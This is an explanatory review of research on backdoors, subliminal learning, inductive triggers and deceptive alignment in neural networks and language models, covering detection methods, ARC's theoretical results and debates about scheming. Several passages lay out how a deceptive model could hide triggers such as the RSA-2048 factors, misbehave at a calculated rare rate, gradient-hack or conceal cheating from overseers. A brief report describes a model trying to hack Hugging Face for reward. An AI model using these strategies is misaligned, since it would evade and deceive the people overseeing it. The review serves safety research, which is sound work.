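For one ImageNet classifier, the search produced a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture. It made the network give the same wrong answer on 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures. A planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. They also found triggers in text classifiers. Adding the word "tomatoes" to favourable film reviews made one classifier judge about 90% of them unfavourable.

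Tao and colleagues trace these triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data. For instance, a classifier trained on pictures that nearly always show cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. The trigger exploits a pattern the network learned because it helped on the training data. Retraining on pictures that contained the discovered triggers removed the weaknesses they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

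They consider natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from an American intelligence research programme, reaches a milder conclusion. One of the programme's teams optimised patches to fool traffic-sign classifiers, including both clean networks and networks with planted triggers. The planted triggers almost always worked, while no patch of similar size and position worked more than 80% of the time on the clean networks. The two results don't really contradict each other, because the team allowed only patches that resembled the planted ones, and many of its networks had been trained to resist small disturbances.

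The same experiment found planted triggers by accident. Some patches worked more than 80% of the time on tampered networks and changed a class of sign that had a planted trigger. In 73% of these cases, the patch led to the same wrong answer as the planted trigger, and most of these patches looked like the trigger. The attackers in this programme mostly planted triggers through the training data and let gradient descent determine how the network implemented them. That often produced a trigger that a simple search could recover, whereas the cryptographic constructions have proofs that no efficient search can recover their triggers.

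Reese and colleagues are much less optimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible. These models accept far more possible inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The researchers' conclusion is a practical judgement about existing tools and is not backed by a hardness proof, but it means that the success with image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

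### A fondness for cats, passed on in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
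2. Throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. The experimenters chose this preference, but nobody designed how the numbers encoded it. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The shared starting weights therefore work a little like a key, though not a secret one, because anyone who has the original model can train a copy on the numbers and see how it behaves.

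Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training shortcut that leaves a model's large tables of weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full training adjusts almost 17 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction, the smallest kind, has only 8,192. Nief and colleagues found that the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight.

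In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this. When they tuned the step size separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, the student named cats 87% of the time after rank-1 training and 3% after full training. Penalising large weight changes and training on more lists also strengthened the effect. Full training needed far more data than low-rank training to pass on the preference.

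Feng and colleagues suspect that the student picks up the teacher's preference because training favours simple solutions. A student that can change only a little can't learn the quirks of thousands of separate lists, but one small shift towards the teacher's preference accounts for many of them at once. If they are right, the bias that tends to keep out an unused mechanism can also bring in an unwanted trait, because the trait helps the student predict its training data.

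The experiments also produced an unplanned trigger. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using the standard opening instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. A rank-32 version tested with the same instruction named wolves 50.4% of the time. With an empty instruction, it did so 12.9% of the time, close to the original model's 8.9%. They then switched the correction on and off at different places in the text. For cat and eagle preferences, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. Testing only with an empty instruction would therefore have missed most of the wolf preference, but the researchers located the trigger with a fairly simple experiment.

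Subliminal learning also doesn't work consistently. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked clearly in only one of four models and failed for statements such as "AI is superior to humans". According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Llama 3 models show little subliminal learning under the standard method, but training only the weights that represent individual tokens produces it. To explain some of the failures, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns to add a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity, much as the teacher's instruction does. When adding such a list by hand couldn't make the model favour an animal, as with raccoons and frogs, the preference didn't transfer either.

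More worrying traits can sometimes pass through the same channel. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated working environment can transfer, though small changes in the set-up can prevent this.

Filtering the data doesn't help much, because there is nothing in it for a reader to notice. The trait is easier to find in the weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recover a trait without knowing what it is, by training copies of one model on several tasks from the same teacher. The trait should change the weights by about the same amount each time, while the changes from useful skills should vary with the task. Suppose three training runs move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of some skill. The average change is five times larger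 for the skill. Dividing each average by the variance across runs gives about 150 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

Egan and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using nine tasks to estimate the direction and a tenth to check it. Removing the right amount of that direction eliminated the animal preference without hurting the model's performance on the task. A large change along it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to an investigator. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, and it assumes that a trait affects every task in the same way. They leave backdoors, which act only under certain conditions, for future work. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another method that identifies a trait from the original model and the student's weight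 changes, without the training data.

### Triggers that models work out for themselves

A language model can also respond to a trigger that never appeared in its fine-tuning data. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. Nothing in the fine-tuning data linked 1984 to bad behaviour. The model made that link using what it had already learned about the films. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor.

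The experimenters designed the data to produce this result, but a developer could presumably assemble similar data by accident. The experiment also gives little evidence about how hard such a trigger is to find, because the experimenters already knew which year to try.

One attempt at a general detector failed on this kind of trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identifies features of a model's internal activity that several kinds of planted backdoor share. Strengthening or weakening those features controls the planted behaviour. The same features did not capture an inductive backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model. Other tools might do better, but the evidence that searching worked is weakest in this case.

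Some safety methods might create triggers as a side effect. Inoculation prompting tries to stop a model from picking up a bad trait by adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the trait. The model may then learn to show the trait whenever it sees a similar instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) measures these triggers by comparing the trained model with the original. For example, if switching from a neutral prompt to a suspect one raises the share of answers showing the trait from 10% to 30% in the trained model and from 5% to 20% in the original, the trigger's strength is 5 percentage points (20 minus 15). In one experiment, where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, the paper found no clear new trigger and at most a slight increase under prompts related to the training topic.

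### Networks that trained to keep a secret

In one early experiment, the loss rewarded secrecy directly. Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, trained three small networks called Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice takes a 16-bit message and a 16-bit key and produces a coded version. Bob is trained to recover the message from the coded version and the key, and Eve from the coded version alone. The loss for Alice and Bob rises with Bob's errors, and also as Eve's errors move away from 8 wrong bits out of 16, the number expected from guessing. Eve trains at the same time, with two steps for each of theirs.

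The key was as long as the message and changed every time, so Alice could have used a one-time pad, which flips each message bit whose matching key bit is 1. This method reveals nothing about the message, even to an eavesdropper with unlimited time.

The networks learned something weaker. Six of the 20 runs failed outright. For the other 14, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against each pair. The best new Eve against each pair got between 4.67 and 6.97 of the 16 bits wrong, averaging 6.1, while guessing would get 8 wrong on average. Abadi and Andersen counted a run as successful if the best Eve got at least 6 wrong, and half of the 20 runs succeeded. In a harder version with public keys, most runs failed. One resisted five new Eves, but after Alice and Bob trained further, Eve could read their messages.

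Coutinho and colleagues (2018) later found that this kind of training is more likely than not to produce an insecure code unless the adversary is stronger. With a stronger adversary, their networks learned the one-time pad. How secure the code becomes thus seems to depend heavily on the adversary used in training. These networks were tiny, though, and a larger system might do better.

### Mechanisms that nobody could have reported

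These published cases include only behaviour that someone noticed. A mechanism that no feasible search can reveal would go unnoticed unless its trigger turned up by chance, so the published cases would look much the same whether or not such mechanisms exist.

How much we learn from a search that finds nothing depends on how often it detects mechanisms that are present. Suppose a search catches nine out of ten mechanisms and finds none in 100 networks. If 5% of networks contained one, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding none, so the result is evidence that fewer than 5% do. But if the search catches only one in a thousand, there would be a 90% chance of finding none even if all 100 networks contained one. The TrojAI programme could measure how well its detectors worked because its staff knew which networks had planted triggers, but those measurements apply only to the kinds of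 trigger they planted. Any efficient search for a cryptographically hidden mechanism has, by definition, a negligible chance of success.

Even for triggers that are easy to find, the number found depends on the tool. Tao and colleagues found 315 triggers in 56 clean models, while existing scanners found at most 65 in the same models. A better search might well find more than 315.

If training often produced hidden mechanisms whose triggers were common in everyday use, people would see the resulting behaviour without having to find the mechanisms in the weights. But language models already do many odd things that nobody has explained, so a developer who saw one more would have little reason to suspect cryptography. A trigger that appears only once in a trillion inputs might never come up.

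These searches may have been easy because they work much as training does. Training builds behaviour by following slopes in the loss, and Tao and colleagues found their triggers by following similar slopes with respect to the input. Chu and colleagues used the same approach to make G produce any photograph they chose, with changes to the map too small to see. Gradient descent may therefore tend to be able to find behaviour that it built gradually. Nobody has proved this, though it would be consistent with the planted signature check, which gives neither training nor a search any slope to follow. This pattern would be less reassuring if the random starting weights already contained a hard-to-reverse function, since training would then have to build only the part that responds to it.

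## Could a deceptive model supply the missing adversary?

The known hidden mechanisms need someone who chooses a key, fits the weights to it and has a reason to conceal the result. Ordinary training involves no such person, but it might produce a model with a reason to conceal something. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later, would gain from hiding those aims, but it would still need a way to do so.

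### Training in the attacker's role

ARC compares deceptive alignment to a backdoor. The honest network corresponds to a robustly aligned model, which keeps behaving well after training. The backdoored network corresponds to a deceptively aligned model, and the trigger corresponds to any clue that training is over. No person tampers with the model, so the training process has to take the attacker's place.

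In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC described this as a worst-case assumption about training, which makes positive results more useful than negative ones. A defence that beats every attacker also beats gradient descent, whatever gradient descent turns out to do. Theorem 5.2 shows that some attacker can beat every efficient defence for programs of reasonable length, but that attacker may be doing things that training never does.

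An attacker without limits always wins, so ARC's game picks the trigger at random before the attacker builds the backdoored function. A deceptive model's trigger would instead come from the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, and the most useful clue would be one that never appears in the training data. Christiano and colleagues call this difference the flaw in their analogy. The random trigger restricts the attacker too much, but the game also gives the attacker too much freedom by letting it pick any function in the class. A real deceptive model would have to arise from a particular architecture and dataset.

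### One input in a trillion

Theorem 4.1 of the same paper gives a condition for when a defender with unlimited computing time can win, based on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, a class has VC dimension 3 if it can produce all eight patterns on some set of three inputs, but not all sixteen on any set of four. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

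Let d be the VC dimension and ε the largest share of inputs on which the honest and backdoored functions may disagree. The best chance of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε times a factor that stays between two fixed constants. The defender therefore wins almost always if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

For a network with a billion parameters, 1/d is about one in a billion. At that rate of disagreement, the attacker can ensure that the defender does no better than guessing. The attacker chooses a billion inputs on which such networks can give every pattern of answers, sets the honest function's answers by coin flips, and reverses the answer on the trigger. Reversing one answer leaves the pattern just as random, so the defender cannot detect the change.

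At much lower rates, the defender can win by training new functions on the suspect function's answers and taking a vote of their outputs. The proof trains each new function on a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, where ε is the rate of altered answers, so that at least four samples in five contain no altered answer. With enough votes, the chance of failure is at most about 15dε. For a billion parameters, bringing this down to 1% requires an ε of about one in 1.5 trillion. At that rate, each new function needs about 300 billion examples, and with the proof's loose constants the defender needs roughly 1,000 new functions. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

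Nobody would run this defence as written. But ARC notes that networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require, and a defence based on learning would also need fewer.

Deceptive alignment at first seems to be something the defender can catch. Suppose a billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion examples. If it misbehaved on one example in a billion, it would misbehave about 20 times during training, and each time training would push against the behaviour. ARC argues that only much rarer misbehaviour is likely to survive, and by the theorem, an unlimited defender can catch misbehaviour that rare.

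### Why the vote might agree with the suspect

Even so, ARC doubts that the defence would transfer. In a deceptive model, the deceptive reasoning also produces the good answers on ordinary inputs. A new model that learns from those answers might arrive at the same reasoning, and then it would vote the same way as the suspect model on the trigger.

How many of the new models did so would depend on how much training runs vary. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the paper that introduced deceptive alignment, considers two possibilities in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* With low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. With high path dependence, accidents early in a run can lead to very different models. A vote among 11 independent models would have an honest majority about 92% of the time if 30% of runs produced deceptive models,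 and about 8% of the time if 70% did.

Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes behave quite differently on new tasks after further training on identical data. But some small networks that learn arithmetic always end up with the exact method, however random their progress looked. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, which is worse for a vote.

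Christiano and colleagues also prove that a defence without retraining works almost as well in the game. The defender draws a random function from the neighbourhood of the suspect one and asks for its answer on the suspect input. A function h has a weight proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m·D),

where D is how often h disagrees with the suspect function, m sets the size of the neighbourhood, and P is a preference among functions that the defender chooses in advance. If mε is 0.01, swapping the honest function for the backdoored one changes each function's chance of being drawn by at most about 2%. The backdoor therefore has almost no influence on the result.

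ARC thinks this version is more promising for deceptive alignment. But its success then depends entirely on P, and ARC worries that many natural preferences would favour deceptive models, because planning towards a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

### Is deception the simpler solution?

A deceptive model and a robustly aligned one can behave identically throughout training, so the loss can't distinguish them. Hubinger concludes that the biases of training determine which one results, and he argues that they favour deception by default. He illustrates the role of bias with a classifier trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped, the network classifies by colour, although classifying by shape would have fitted the training data equally well.

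A preference for simplicity counts against a cipher that doesn't help with the training task, because the cipher lengthens the description of the model without shortening the description of the data. This argument doesn't count against deceptive aims, because they give the model its reason to perform well in training. The relevant comparison is between two models with the same knowledge and planning ability but different aims.

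Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the intended aim and 60 bits to specify some other long-term aim. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, the model with the other aim is about a trillion times as likely as the aligned one. But a capable model already has to understand what its developers want, whether or not it shares that aim. If specifying the intended aim by pointing to this understanding takes only 30 bits, the aligned model becomes about a billion times as likely as the other. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

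Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* puts more weight on the argument that a wide variety of long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, so training could produce such a goal in many ways. But he also points out that a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning, which may hurt its performance. He estimated a probability of about 25% that standard methods would produce a deceptive model if they were used to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to deceive.

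In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that deception is very unlikely if a model understands the intended goal well before it develops long-term goals of its own. He expects that order because early training on text can teach the intended goal without creating long-term goals, which are much harder to train. This argument is strongest if path dependence is high, since what a model learns first matters less if all runs converge on the same solution.

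In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, even Hubinger calls the evidence from training's biases very weak, and says only that it slightly suggests deception is reasonably likely. That seems a fair reading of the whole dispute. It also leaves open whether a deceptive model's mechanisms would be hidden, because a model with a simple deceptive aim might be easy to read.

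### A trigger that overseers cannot produce

A discussion of *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes Christiano's original RSA-2048 example, in which a model behaves badly when its input contains the solution to a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, too large for any known method to factor on ordinary computers. Even an adversary who understands the model perfectly therefore can't find an input that makes it misbehave. But if somebody eventually publishes the factors, perhaps with the help of a large quantum computer, the deployed model may encounter them.

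Hubinger credits the example to Christiano and, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, generalises it to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. It may not even be clear that any input satisfies the condition. A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests a text whose SHA-512 hash, a standard 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text almost certainly exists, but there is no proof, so an inspector couldn't show that the trigger could ever occur.

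When the interviewer for The Inside View doubted that any user would type in the factors of RSA-2048, Hubinger replied that a model that waits would need only a rare opportunity. A model with internet access could also check whether anyone had published the factors. He still calls this a toy example. The date is a more ordinary clue, though developers can fake it in a prompt, unlike a factorisation.

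The weights need to contain very little for this kind of trigger to work. In the planted backdoors, the attacker chose a key and fitted the network to it. Here, whoever set the challenge chose the primes long ago for an unrelated purpose, and the product is public. The check could be readable in the network, just as a locksmith can read the electronic door lock's program without learning the code. The check would still count as a hidden mechanism, because the weights don't help anyone produce the trigger, but its existence wouldn't be hidden.

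The example also avoids the flat loss that makes a signature check hard to learn. To check a factorisation, a model only has to multiply two numbers, and training rewards arithmetic and the use of calculators for other reasons. The weights wouldn't even have to encode RSA-2048, because a model that had reasoned its way to waiting for strong evidence of deployment could think of a suitable test when it needed one. A search of the weights for a stored trigger would then find nothing. An inspector would have to find the model's general disposition to behave differently once it has such evidence, and no hardness assumption implies that this disposition is hard to find.

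Hubinger's post explores an approach of Christiano's that looks directly for the disposition to misbehave. The adversary describes an input that would make the model misbehave, for example "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to write it. An overseer then judges from the model's internals what the model would probably do on such an input. The described input must be one that could plausibly come up, because any model would fail if the description were "a situation in which this model would attack people".

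A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests editing the model so that its internal check passes. This could raise false alarms, because a harmless model may contain a part that predicts a hostile opponent's actions, and the edit could turn those predictions into hostile behaviour. Another commenter replies that the model might obfuscate the check so that nobody could find it to edit. The factoring example doesn't do this, because it hides only the trigger. Hiding the check would again require an obfuscator, which no known part of ordinary training supplies.

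Overseers also get another chance at run time. *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* points out that once the factors are public, overseers can use them to examine what the model is about to do. This helps only if the overseers act before the model does.

A model that could not tell training from deployment might instead misbehave at random, relying entirely on the misbehavior being rare. Hubinger works out the best rate of misbehavior for a model that cares only about misbehaving at some point after training. If training has ten times as many steps as deployment, a model using that rate would get through training without misbehaving about 39% of the time, and would then have about a 9% chance of misbehaving in deployment.

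### Penalties that reward concealment

Selection could favour concealment even if the model never reasoned about its overseers. In a thought experiment by Halstead and Westover, a user asks a model to solve a problem by a particular method, but the model reaches the answer by another method and has no time to start again. It can admit this or claim to have followed the instructions. Other things being equal, a grader that sees only the final output will score the false claim higher. Training on those scores strengthens whatever led to the false claim.

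In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that if penalties for cheating produce models that still seek reward but avoid getting caught, those models also have an incentive to stop people from detecting the problem and retraining them. He also thinks that current systems already recognize when someone is evaluating them, and that if a capable system drifted toward ambitious long-term aims, training would reinforce the drift because it would make the system look more aligned.

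The recent evidence is about behaviour. It suggests that training can teach a model to get past the checks in use, but it doesn't show whether the model's weights could defeat every efficient inspection. Christiano mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. In the experiments Hubinger describes to The Inside View, training against a planted bad behaviour sometimes stopped it on the test inputs but left it intact on the real trigger.

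How thoroughly a mechanism is hidden probably depends on how developers use their detectors. If a detector's score is part of the loss, every training step can adjust the weights to lower that score. The pressure toward hiding is much weaker if developers only inspect finished models and discard the ones that fail. Keeping one model out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of selection, far too little to assemble a cipher by luck. Christiano notes that researchers also adjust their methods until the results look better, and this selection accumulates. A hundred rounds of keeping the best of ten would supply about 330 bits.

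Either way, the selection pressure ends once the detector stops firing, so a detector that developers kept out of the process might still work. Selection alone doesn't explain how a model that evades one detector would come to evade all of them.

### Could the model do the hiding itself?

A model that understood cryptography might take that step deliberately. During training, it normally affects its own weights only through its outputs, which influence the loss and so the next update. Some researchers worry about "gradient hacking", in which a model steers its own training this way. A model might preserve an aim by consistently behaving well, but writing an obfuscated program into billions of weights looks much harder, because the model would have to predict and control how each output affects a huge number of them at once.

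The difficulty disappears if the model can edit weights directly or write the training code for its successor. It could then run the same algorithms as the dishonest firm, choosing the key first and fitting the weights to it. The theorems about planted backdoors would apply, since none of them requires the attacker to be human. But this would no longer be ordinary training, because the model would have planted the backdoor deliberately.

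### Obfuscated enough to matter

ARC finds the looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible in a trained network than the exact cryptographic kind, and the looser kind could still make deception harder to detect in practice.

A small example by Thomas Read, which Christiano and colleagues include in their paper, shows how a trigger can escape a sensible test without any cryptography. An honest formula takes a string of bits and outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. For four bits, the backdoored version is

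(((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂) or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

It agrees with the honest formula on every input except 1110, where it outputs 1 instead of 0. The same pattern works for longer strings. With 128 bits, the two formulas disagree on one input out of about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

An inspector might hope to catch the trigger by looking for a logic gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. In Read's formula there isn't one. On random inputs, every gate receives every possible combination at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger produces nothing out of the ordinary at any single gate. But school algebra turns the formula into

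(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄).

In the 128-bit version, the first bracket requires 127 bits to be 1 at once, which almost never happens by chance. An inspector who rewrote the formula would see the trigger immediately.

Looser obfuscation of this kind can defeat detection when time is short. If a developer has three weeks to decide whether to release a model, a mechanism that would take five years to find is as well hidden as one protected by a lattice problem. But looser obfuscation has no proof of security, so one better tool could expose the mechanism, as rewriting does for Read's formula.

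A deceptive model would also give an inspector more evidence than a planted backdoor does. A signature check has no visible effect until a valid signature arrives, while deceptive reasoning would have to operate throughout training because it is what makes the model behave well. Christiano and colleagues think that a method that can detect how a model concluded it was in training should transfer well to real cases of deceptive alignment. They have few examples of such methods so far, and the clearest one works on decision trees.

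An honest model may also reason about whether it is in training. If current systems already recognise evaluations, finding that recognition inside a model is weak evidence about its aims. An inspector would have to distinguish a model that notices a test and behaves as usual from one that behaves well only because it noticed. That difficulty could prevent the inspector from detecting deception even in a network whose weights were otherwise easy to read.
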